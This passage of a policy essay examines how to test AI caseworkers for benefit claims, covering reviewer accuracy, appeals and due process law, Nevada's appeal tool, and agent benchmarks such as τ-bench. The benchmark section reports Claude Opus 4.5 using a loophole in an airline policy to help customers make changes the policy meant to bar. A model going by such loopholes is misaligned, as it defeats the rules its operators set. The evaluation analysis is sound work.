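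Green also criticises the idea that officials should regularly overrule an algorithm to prove that their review is real. If an agency distrusts a system enough to want frequent corrections, it should fix the system or stop using it. Some laws restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, but an agency may be able to satisfy their wording by having an official approve every decision.

The hotline study is the best evidence against Green's pessimism, and Green cites it as an exception. Much of Green's evidence also comes from a different kind of task, in which a judge predicts something that can't be looked up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such predictions from diagnosis, where a person can in principle find out the truth. An official can check the income in a draft against a payslip. Whether Denise had good cause is harder to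 check, but the official can at least find out whether anybody asked her about the weekend shift.

Green wants agencies to supervise algorithms, and proposes that before using one, an agency should publish its reasons, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. This seems right even if Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. A well-run hotline could produce that evidence, unlike an agency relying on an untested promise of oversight. Getting public approval would take time, though, and some of the harm from the delay would fall on people waiting in a backlog.

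The point about blame is harder to answer. Suppose an official has four minutes to approve an AI's refusal of Denise's claim and misses that the employer's letter was about somebody else. The official made a mistake, but whoever set the four-minute limit made it much more likely.

### Who has time to check?

On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI agents and network security, not benefit claims, and wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and be monitored continuously. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping people in the loop.

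A benefits office can run short of reviewers in the same way. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 determinations a week and a proper check takes 15 minutes. The office needs 2,500 hours of checking, or about 71 people working 35 hours each. If it has 20 reviewers, they can spend about four minutes on each draft or check 28% of the drafts properly.

Suppose a proper check catches 80% of mistakes and a four-minute check catches 20%. Properly checking a random 28% of drafts would catch about 22% of all mistakes (0.28 × 0.8), hardly more than giving every draft a four-minute check. But if 2,000 of the drafts are denials, the office could properly check all of them and still have time to check 800 grants. It would then catch 80% of the wrongful denials but only about 8% of the wrongful grants.

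That trade-off may be worthwhile if wrongful denials do much more harm than wrongful grants. But the office should then say openly that nobody checks most grants, and test the AI as a system that decides grants alone. It shouldn't count a signature on the other 7,200 as a safeguard.

### Measuring the reviewers

None of these experiments had benefits officials check a language model's draft determinations, so an agency has to test its own reviewers. It can give them a mix of correct drafts and drafts with planted mistakes, at their normal workload. The main measures are the share of planted mistakes they catch and correct, the share of correct drafts they wrongly overrule, and the time they take per case.

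Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that reviewers correct, and o the share of its correct drafts that they wrongly overrule. After review, the error rate is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of an AI caseworker's mistakes and wrongly overrule 4% of its correct drafts. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 11.2%. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reviewers raise the error rate to 5.8%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct drafts to wrongly overrule.

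Review may still be worthwhile if it prevents the more harmful kind of mistake. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 denials, 50 of them wrong. They correct 30 of the 50 and wrongly overturn 38 of the other 950, so total mistakes rise from 50 to 58. But if a wrongful award counts as 1 point of harm and a wrongful denial as 5, total harm falls from 250 points to 138 (20 × 5 + 38).

The share of drafts that reviewers change is a much worse measure of whether they catch mistakes. A reviewer who changes 5% of drafts may be correcting the worst ones or spoiling good ones. A reviewer who approves everything may be careless, or may have had a week of correct drafts. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only by using files with known answers.

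The planted mistakes should be realistic and of different kinds. A wrong start date may contradict a document in the file, so a careful reader can find it. A refusal based on the weekend shift may match every document and still be wrong because nobody asked Denise for her side. A reviewer can catch that mistake only by noticing that her account is missing. The evaluator should report results for the two kinds separately, since a reviewer could be very good at catching the first kind and still miss nearly all of the second.

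Deciding how often to plant mistakes is harder. In Los Angeles, up to 47% of a caseworker's suggestions were wrong. Reviewers who find a bad draft in every second file will probably stay alert, but in real work they might find one in 50. If an evaluator plants mistakes at that rate, 800 files will contain only 16. Reviewers who catch eight could have a true catch rate from about 25% to 75%. With 200 planted mistakes, the margin would shrink to about seven points either way, but the test would need 10,000 files.

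An agency could reach that number by spreading the planted mistakes over several months of ordinary work, as long as it stops each one before it affects a claimant. This would also test reviewers with their usual backlog and interruptions. Colorado's officials worked differently in a trial, and reviewers might too if they know that this week's files are a test.

Some officials should decide the same claims without seeing an AI draft. If they do as well in the same time, the agency is paying for software that neither improves decisions nor saves time. The agency can run this comparison on past claims, but should give both groups the same time and facts.

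The same measures can test attempts to help reviewers. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding verbatim quotations from the rules so that caseworkers can check an answer. They are less hopeful about warnings, which could also reduce trust in good advice. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. If a new warning doubles the share of mistakes that reviewers catch but also doubles the share of correct drafts they overrule, it may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling correct drafts from incorrect ones.

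## Can people contest an AI caseworker's decision, and can that be tested?

An official checking the refusal of Denise's claim may not notice that nobody asked for her account of the weekend shift, but Denise will notice immediately if she learns that the shift decided her case. Appeals can therefore catch mistakes that reviewers miss, provided that claimants manage to appeal and the agency acts on the result.

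### What has to go right

Suppose the employer never offered Denise the shift, so the agency was wrong to deny her the money. To get it, she has to learn of the refusal, understand the reason, see the evidence, reach someone who will take her appeal, manage without income while she waits, and get a reviewer who can change the result. If each step works for 90% of wrongly refused people, and the failures are unrelated, about 53% will get through all six (0.9⁶). The agency then has to find everyone else it refused for the same bad reason.

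Some people never see the letter. Lukoff points out in *Mailing It In* that mailed paper is still the standard form of notice in American benefit programmes. He argues that due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, requires agencies to use modern technology that is reasonably likely to reach people. If Denise's letter goes to an old address and the deadline runs from the day it was posted, she may lose her right to appeal before she knows she has it.

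The letter also has to give a reason she can dispute, such as "your employer offered you a weekend day shift". She can do little with "you did not show good cause". In a 2009 talk, *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron said that when an automated decision goes against people, they often can't tell whether a defective algorithm, wrong facts or both produced it. Sometimes the agency may not know either. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and co-authors mention a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Such an agency would probably struggle to cite a specific rule in a letter.

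Denise also needs the employer's statement and, if an AI caseworker drafted the refusal, a record of how it did so. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes earlier benefit systems that lacked audit trails, so people challenging a decision could not trace the reason for it. For a language model, the agency would have to save its instructions, its version, its drafts and the documents it read. Asking the model afterwards why it refused her would not replace that record, because it will write a new explanation that may have little to do with how it produced the refusal.

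The claimant then has to lodge the appeal. Nevada's new unemployment system lets people file and view appeals online, with resources in English and Spanish, according to The Nevada Independent. This helps people who are comfortable with websites, but an agency also has to take appeals from people who aren't. If a chatbot can discuss appeals but can't register one, someone could miss the deadline because they think the conversation counted as filing.

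Denise gets no benefit while she waits, because the agency turned down a new claim. People who already receive a benefit can sometimes keep it until a hearing if the agency wants to stop it. A correct ruling after four months may come too late to save Denise's tenancy.

The reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision and enough independence to use it. Citron (2008) warned in *Technological Due Process* that hearing officers tend to presume computers are infallible. A reviewer who reads only the first official's file and an AI summary of it may well repeat the mistake.

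Even if Denise wins her appeal, the ruling may help nobody else. Tribunal rulings against Robodebt, for example, were ignored. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) builds a framework from a review of research on contestable AI. The framework includes explanations and human review for individuals, tools for outsiders to scrutinise a system, and quality checks after launch. The last two matter most for repeated mistakes, since each claimant sees only one decision.

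### Due process in American law

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. According to Eubanks in *Automating Inequality*, the hearing involves timely and adequate notice, disclosure of the opposing evidence, an impartial decision-maker, cross-examination and the right to hire a lawyer.

The Court was less generous in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It told courts to weigh three factors: the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost. *Goldberg* still protects people on welfare, but in other programmes courts use this balancing test to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires.

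Citron argued that this test works badly for software. Suppose it would cost $200,000 to find out why a system refused one man a benefit worth $6,000. The inquiry looks absurd if a court considers only his claim, but if the same fault caused 1,000 such refusals, the refused benefits total $6 million. *Mathews* directs courts to consider the risk of error across cases in general, so a judge could count all 1,000. In practice, though, a man with one refusal letter seldom has evidence about the other 999. Part of Citron's remedy was to make quality control inquisitorial, so that officials examine the system themselves instead of leaving each claimant to expose its faults.

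Denise has a more specific protection under the Social Security Act, which requires states to give people refused unemployment benefits a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. This entitles her to a hearing whether a person or a machine wrote the refusal, but not to benefits while she waits for it.

The main guidance on federal agencies' use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB directs agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. According to National Law Review, these include testing before launch, human oversight, remedies or appeals for the people affected, and a duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply. Agencies can waive the safeguards if they publicly report a justification. FAS, a science-policy group, wrote in 2026 that the memo is more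 flexible than the Biden administration's version and that this makes consistent implementation harder.

The memo applies to the VA but not to state unemployment agencies. An agency could also meet the duty to offer appeals with a procedure that hardly anyone manages to use.

### Rights in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that is based solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on the last exception.

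An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that riskier in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A claimant could make the same argument about an official who approves nearly every AI draft, though this would extend the ruling from a credit score to a draft inside one agency.

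In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form a person can understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. This standard is useful for an AI caseworker because an evaluator can change the data and check whether the result changes as the explanation said it would.

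Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. A person who considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right can cover an AI draft that an official has properly reviewed. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one.

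It is unclear whether Article 86 protects a benefits claimant today. The Act generally began to apply on August 2, 2026, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not set a later date for Article 86. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for classifying such systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. A claimant can argue that the right already applies because the Act's list includes benefits. The agency can reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. Public authorities also have until August 2, 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line with the Act, which could delay the right further.

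The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the change has applied since February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, as long as they inform the person and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so they will still affect many disability claims.

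These laws set out what people can ask for, but not how many of them must get it. An agency that counts its appeals can easily misjudge how many people get what they ask for.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Of the 1,000 people wrongly refused, 50 appeal. So do 90 of the 9,000 whom the agency was right to refuse. A perfect tribunal reverses the 50 and upholds the 90:

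Reversal rate: 50 / (50 + 90) = 36%

Error rate of the refusals: 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%

Share of the errors found: 50 / 1,000 = 5%

A journalist who sees the first figure may report that over a third of the agency's refusals are wrong, which is more than three times the true rate. A manager may reply that only 50 of 10,000 refusals, or 0.5%, turned out to be mistakes, which is one-twentieth of the true rate.

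The reversal rate can also stay the same when the agency improves. If the agency cuts its wrong refusals from 1,000 to 100 and half of the people wrongly refused appeal, the tribunal reverses 50 of about 140 decisions, the same rate as before. An evaluator who compared only reversal rates would miss the improvement.

Real tribunals make mistakes too. If this one missed 20% of the wrong refusals and wrongly reversed 10% of the right ones, it would reverse 40 wrong refusals and nine right ones. The reversal rate would be 35%, almost the same as the perfect tribunal's, but nine of the 49 successful claimants would not have been entitled to anything. Some refusals are also reversed without anyone having made a mistake. Denise might win with a document that did not exist when the agency decided. Evaluators should read the tribunal's reasons and separate decisions that were wrong on the evidence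 in the file, those that were wrong because nobody asked the right question, and those that were reversed because of later events.

To estimate the error rate, the agency has to review refusals that nobody appealed. In this example there are 9,860, of which 950 are wrong. A random sample of 500 would include about 48 wrong refusals, enough to put the error rate between 7% and 12%. The reviewers would have to phone some of the people who were refused to hear their side.

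Appeals are still worth reading closely because they come from people who know facts the agency doesn't. They help identify what kinds of mistakes occur, but they are a poor measure of how many there are.

### Nevada's AI on the appeal side

Nevada has added a language model to its unemployment appeals. The state began working with Google in September 2023 because it had too many appeals for its referees, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). A referee holds a hearing by video, and software transcribes it. The AI compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify. In a description published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, Nevada calls the tool an assistant that will not replace referees.

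In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, from March 2026, the state agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that teaching its AI tool to make accurate rulings was taking "a lot longer than we thought." In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not process all the documents. Sewell said both faults had been fixed. The agency had spent $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million and expected to start using the tool within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in the same outlet by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, described the tool as in use. No accuracy figures from live cases seem to be public.

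The contract requires the tool to be right nine times in ten, as judged by state workers who check its decisions. If the agency's original decision should be upheld in 90% of appeals, a tool that upheld every decision would meet this target without ever helping a claimant. If only 70% should be upheld, the same tool would score 70%. Interpreting the target therefore requires knowing how many decisions should be upheld, which the target doesn't include. An evaluator should report separately how often the tool is right when the claimant should win and when the claimant should lose.

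The time savings also depend on the case. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in 5 minutes, while a person takes 10 minutes to several hours, but that a referee's review adds another 10 to 30 minutes. A three-hour decision could therefore take 35 minutes or less, but a 10-minute one would take at least 15. The tool could still help claimants a great deal if complicated cases cause most of the delay.

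Nevada does not ask claimants to consent to an AI processing their appeal, and The Nevada Independent's opinion piece says it is unclear whether they will be told. Driscoll blames the repeal of Biden-era guidance, which he says would have required notice and appeal rights. But that guidance, like its replacement, was addressed to federal agencies, so a Nevada claimant would have needed state law to enforce it. State Senator Dina Neal plans to reintroduce an AI oversight bill in 2027.

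A mistake at this stage is hard to correct. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the AI leaves Denise's rota out of its draft and the referee misses the omission, a judge may have to accept the finding that she could have worked the weekend shift.

The risk grows if an agency also uses AI for the first decision. Suppose an AI caseworker wrongly refuses 100 people, and a referee working alone would reverse 80 of the refusals. If a similar model drafts the appeal decisions, it might repeat the mistake in 90 cases and correct it in 10. If the referee then catches 40% of the bad drafts and accepts all the good ones, only 46 people win (36 + 10). These figures are invented, but an agency can measure the real ones by giving the appeal tool cases that its first-stage system got wrong. A random set of old appeals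 would be a poor test of this risk, because people made most of the mistakes in those cases.

### When claimants use AI too

Claimants can now use a language model to write their appeals. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for services where language models may have caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries. Language models did much of the searching, and people checked the results. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified as possible cases. Nine of these were in benefits and social protection, and others involved court claims and public comments on energy policy.

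To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 of the 84 cases. In most cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest of the process by hand. Requests became more complicated in about 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

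The closest example to Denise's appeal comes from Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits. Some of these courts saw their caseload rise 55% in 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. Some submissions were more than 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the claimants' chances of winning had risen.

The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and demand for benefits rises when governments change the rules or people lose work. Officials may also notice AI more readily in a long, fluent letter than in a short form. The figure of 84 therefore depends on what people noticed and reported, and the true total could be much higher or lower.

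American federal courts offer a comparison. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that more people have filed civil cases without a lawyer since generative AI became public, with no corresponding improvement in results. Some people are using AI to file hopeless cases. But if many more people appealed and the success rate stayed the same, many more would win.

A falling success rate can be a good sign if more wrongly refused people are appealing. At the agency with 10,000 refusals, for example, AI help might raise appeals by wrongly refused people from 50 to 300, and appeals by rightly refused people from 90 to 1,700.

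| | Few people appeal | AI makes appealing easy |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 50 | 300 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused | 90 | 1,700 |
| Reversal rate with a perfect tribunal | 36% | 15% |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 5% | 30% |

The tribunal now corrects six times as many mistakes, but it has 14 times as many appeals to hear, so its reversal rate has fallen. An official who watches only that rate will think that people are wasting the tribunal's time. To some extent they are, and if the tribunal can't hire more staff, the 300 people with good cases will wait behind the 1,700 without.

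Governments can respond quickly by making it harder to apply, for example with fees, limits on the number of requests or compulsory in-person appointments. They took such steps in 14 of the 84 cases. In 21, they introduced AI tools, mostly for a single step such as spotting forged medical certificates. Schmitz and colleagues expect the obstacles to work, but warn that they deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. Many countries also prohibit fees for welfare applications. A short form where people state which fact the agency got wrong and can add evidence seems a better first response, because weak appeals would be quicker to read, and people with a good case would find it no harder to appeal.

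### Can a reader find the decisive fact?

An agency can test its notices on people before it sends them to claimants. It could give readers the true facts of Denise's case and a letter refusing her claim, then ask which fact decided the case, whether that fact is right, and what they would send to disprove it. This is a more demanding test than asking whether the letter was clear, because a reader may find the letter clear and still not realise that the refusal depends on a shift nobody offered.

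Some of the letters should contain no mistake, so that a reader who disputes everything doesn't get full marks. The readers should resemble the agency's claimants, including people who read on a phone or in a second language, and the test should also record how many find the deadline and the way to appeal. If 80% of readers spot the false shift in one version of the letter and 45% in another, the agency has a good reason to send the first, even if its lawyers prefer the second.

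The stated reason also has to be the real one. Suppose an AI caseworker tells Denise by letter that it refused her claim because of the weekend shift. The evaluator removes the shift from the file, changes nothing else and runs the claim 20 times. If the system now grants the claim in 19 runs, the letter was probably accurate. If it still refuses in 18, Denise could prove she didn't work the shift and still be refused.

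If the system still refuses the claim in this test, the explanation was not necessarily false. The refusal may have had two reasons, each sufficient by itself, such as the shift and a brother who could have stayed with Denise's father, so removing either one would change nothing. The evaluator should remove both. If the system then grants the claim, the fault was that the letter mentioned only one reason. Evaluators also need to keep the edited file consistent. If they delete the employer's offer but leave Denise's reply to it, the system may be responding to a confusing file.

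### Does new evidence change the decision?

A system that reconsiders its own refusals can fail by ignoring evidence or by giving in to pressure. To test for both, an evaluator can take a claim the system refused and create several versions of it, each with something different added. In this invented example, each version runs 20 times on two systems, and the table shows how often each system reverses the refusal.

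| What Denise adds | Correct result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The same argument, sent five times | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A 40-page AI-written appeal with no new facts | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| The employer's rota, which shows that there was no weekend day shift | 20 | 3 | 19 |

System B would do better on a test that included only the rota, and System A would do better on a test of firmness alone. Subtracting the reversals prompted by repetition from those prompted by evidence gives 3 for A and 7 for B, out of a possible 20, so neither is fit to reconsider claims.

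System A may tend to stick to its earlier decision. To check, the evaluator can give it the complete file, including the rota, without telling it about the earlier refusal. If it now grants the claim in 19 runs instead of three, the earlier refusal is influencing the result, and the agency should have a fresh run or a person decide the appeal.

The test must carefully define mere insistence. Denise's statement that nobody offered her a shift is evidence the first time she makes it, even without a document, because she was there. The system should consider it and probably ask the employer for proof. If her fifth message only repeats the first, it adds no evidence. A rule that counted only documents as evidence would make the system look resistant to pressure while shutting out people whose employers put nothing in writing.

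The evaluator should also write the same appeal in two ways, once as a few blunt sentences and once in polished legal prose. Both versions state the same facts, so they should get the same result. If the polished version wins more often, claimants who have better AI tools to write their appeals will get more money. The polished version can also cite an invented court case, to test whether the system looks it up or repeats it in the decision.

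### How long does a correction take?

Evaluators should measure the time from the wrong refusal to the day the money reaches Denise's account. A tribunal ruling within 30 days does her little good if the payment system takes another ten weeks to reopen her claim.

Measures of how long corrections take have to include people who are still waiting. Suppose 100 people deserve a correction. Sixty get their money after an average of 30 days, and the other 40 have been waiting for 200 days. Counting only the completed cases makes the agency look quick. It would be more honest to report that 60% had their money within 200 days and 40% were still waiting.

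Correcting similar cases after a successful appeal needs a separate test. The evaluator can copy 10,000 closed files and change the decisions in 300 of them to reflect one mistake, such as ignoring every spoken request for a shift change. The evaluator then gives the staff responsible for corrections one successful appeal and asks them to find the other cases with the same mistake. If they flag 240 of the 300 but also flag 400 sound decisions, they have found 80% of the mistakes, and 240 of the 640 flagged files need to be reopened.

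A keyword search will probably miss people who wrote "I told my boss" or "she said she'd see", so staff may have to rerun all 10,000 claims with the corrected instructions and look at every decision that changes. Some will change by chance, so staff should also rerun the claims with the old instructions to see how many change without the correction. The evaluator should record how many days all this takes and whether the agency pays the people it finds without making each of them appeal.

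## Can a simulated environment capture casework?

Editing Denise's file and rerunning it tests a single decision. To handle a whole claim, an AI caseworker must also ask questions, look up rules and change records. Testing this requires a simulated environment, where its actions don't affect real people. Researchers have built many such environments for customer service and a few for public services.

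### How an agent benchmark works

The best-known simulated environment of this kind is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), from June 2024. Its current successor is Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026. Each task has a written policy, a database, a customer simulated by a second language model, and a target state for the database. The agent talks to the customer, consults the policy and uses tools that change the records. When the conversation ends, software compares the records with the target, regardless of how convincing the agent sounded.

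Denise's claim could be a task of this kind. It would need Oregon's rules, a table with her wages and her employer's reply, and a script for the model that plays her, which might tell it to mention her father only if the agent asks why her schedule mattered. The target might be a finding of good cause and a payment of $412 a week. An agent that asks, learns about her father and enters the correct finding and amount would pass, but so would one that asks nothing, guesses that she had good cause and enters the right amount. An agent that investigates perfectly but mistypes the payment as $421 would fail.

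*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest part of the benchmark, which is set in a bank with 698 policy documents. Its 97 tasks each need, on average, about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. The simulated customers can change the situation halfway through. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The best model at launch completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the documents needed, the best score was 39.7%, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty. Sierra later reported a best score of roughly 37% without that help.

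The benchmark also measures reliability as the chance that an agent completes a task in every one of k separate attempts. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both score 50% on a single attempt. Over four attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 6% (0.5⁴). An agency could keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but the second could fail on any task. In the banking tasks, no agent scored above 13.4% over four attempts.

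### One right answer, a complete policy and a patient customer

Comparing records with a target works only if the target is right, and correct targets were hard to write even for airline bookings. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public leaderboard, reports that 24 of the original 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy prohibited it from cancelling. *SABER* (2025), an audit of the benchmark, also found shopping tasks in which a customer asked to pay "with the credit card" when several were on file. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, and two reviewers who had not written the banking tasks checked all of them.

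A policy can also have a gap that its writers didn't notice. The airline policy prohibited changes to the cheapest tickets, but let passengers upgrade their cabin and then change the flight. Claude Opus 4.5 found this route and helped customers use it. The scoring rubric required a refusal, so Opus lost marks, as Anthropic explains in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Opus stopped offering the route when the policy explicitly ruled out any way to make a change.

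Caseworkers find such routes too. Some VA doctors put patients on pre-admission lists, and some Boston clerks told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. An evaluator can't tell from the final record alone whether a route was a legitimate option or an evasion, so the test also has to include what the rule is for and who may interpret it.

A real claimant may hang up when asked for one more document, but the simulated customer usually keeps answering until the conversation ends, so an agent loses nothing by asking.

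### Do simulated customers behave like people?

One part of construct validity is easy to check by replacing the simulated customers with people and seeing whether the scores hold. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Simulation* with 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, using GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks so that the agent's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%.

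Average success rates were close, but results on individual tasks differed. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Some of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers ran each simulated task only five times. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵).

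The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. A benchmark score of 50% would therefore have been about right for the first group but about ten points too high for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

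The agent's score also depended on which model played the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer agent might cope better with different ways of speaking. An agency could test this by repeating the comparison with a few dozen of its own claimants.

Some missing realism is easy to add. Sierra's benchmark now includes phone calls with accents, street noise, bad lines and interruptions. At launch, text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. They often failed the identity check because they misheard a name or an email address. An agency that plans to have an AI caseworker phone Denise should not rely on a score from typed conversations.

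### What public agencies need from a benchmark

In January 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues published criteria for a benchmark useful to public agencies. They drew the criteria from seven theories about public administration, automation and the spread of technology. Under these criteria, a benchmark should use meaningful tasks, link them into a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, use realistic material, and cover work that public bodies do. It should also report what the system costs to run and how fairly it treats different groups.

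None of the roughly 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks screened with a language model met all the criteria. Cost appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness in 1.9%, and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a process specific to the public sector, in fields such as courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but none covered benefits. Public Benefits Bench, which came out later, covers food aid but scores advice rather than work on records.

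The researchers checked the model's labels against their own on 54 papers. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 1.00 on cost and just under 0.8 on fairness and on public-sector work, but only 0.29 on whether a benchmark tested a process. The model labelled 27% of papers as testing a process, while the researchers labelled 9% that way.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model generally judged criteria to be met more often than they did, so it is unlikely to have missed a benchmark that met every criterion. But it counted fewer papers as public-sector work than they did (15% against 24%) and slightly fewer as reporting cost, so it could have wrongly excluded some papers. The main finding still seems to hold, because a suitable benchmark had to report both cost and fairness, and hardly any reported both. The 1.9% figure is less certain, since the researchers often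 disagreed with each other about what counted as reporting fairness.

None of the criteria mentions appeals or exceptions. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies often attribute the Dutch and Michigan failures to too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. An appeal could count as a later step. But a benchmark could follow a claim through every office, report cost and fairness, and still include no claimant who needed an exception or wanted to challenge the result. The researchers meant their criteria as a minimum, and an agency testing an AI caseworker should add exceptions and appeals.

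### When nothing matches what the person needs

Two benchmarks published since then come closer to casework. The first, *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tests an agent that helps simulated people in Indiana find services such as food aid, shelter or help with a utility bill. The agent has to find out what a person needs, search a database of 3,971 real services drawn from the state's public directory, and recommend one.

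In half of the 240 conversations, nothing matches the person's first request. The agent has to notice that the search found nothing, ask what the person could accept instead, and change only that part of the search. All seven models did much worse on these conversations. Qwen3.7-Max, which had the best overall score, recommended the right service in 82.5% of the ordinary conversations and 52.5% of those that needed an alternative. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.5% to 55.8%.

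Some people contradict themselves, for example by saying both that Thursday morning works for them and that it doesn't. If the agent asks, they clear it up. This table compares them with cooperative users.

| Model | Right service, cooperative user | Right service, contradictory user | Average turns with contradictory user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65% | 50% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 85% | 42% | 7.2 |
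| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 25% | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% | 23% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 19% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73% | 13% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83% | 10% | 7.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recognise a contradiction as something to clear up before searching. The last column suggests another possible cause, the limit of eight turns per conversation. The models that did worst used nearly all eight and may have run out while still asking questions, whereas Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made its recommendation after about four. If so, the limit penalised the caution that Denise needs from a caseworker. Rerunning the conversations with a limit of 16 would show how much of the drop the eight-turn limit caused.

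The benchmark also checks whether the agent's searches include all the person's requirements. GPT-5.4 did best, but only 38.75% of its searches were fully correct. Agents often recommended the right service anyway, just as a caseworker could ignore half of Marcus's rule and still pay him correctly.

To make scoring automatic, Li and colleagues ensured that each need had exactly one right service, though they acknowledge that several may be reasonable for a real person. They also removed about 60% of the directory's records, including many with unclear opening hours or document requirements. A human adviser would have to phone some of the places with unclear hours.

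### Records without a task

In *Read and Ignore*, agents usually read public-service records but seldom produced anything. Kozachek and Srivastava gave each agent only a folder of files and open-ended instructions, with no simulated user. Each folder contained unfinished business, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data, and the researchers could check against the records whether an agent had resolved it correctly.

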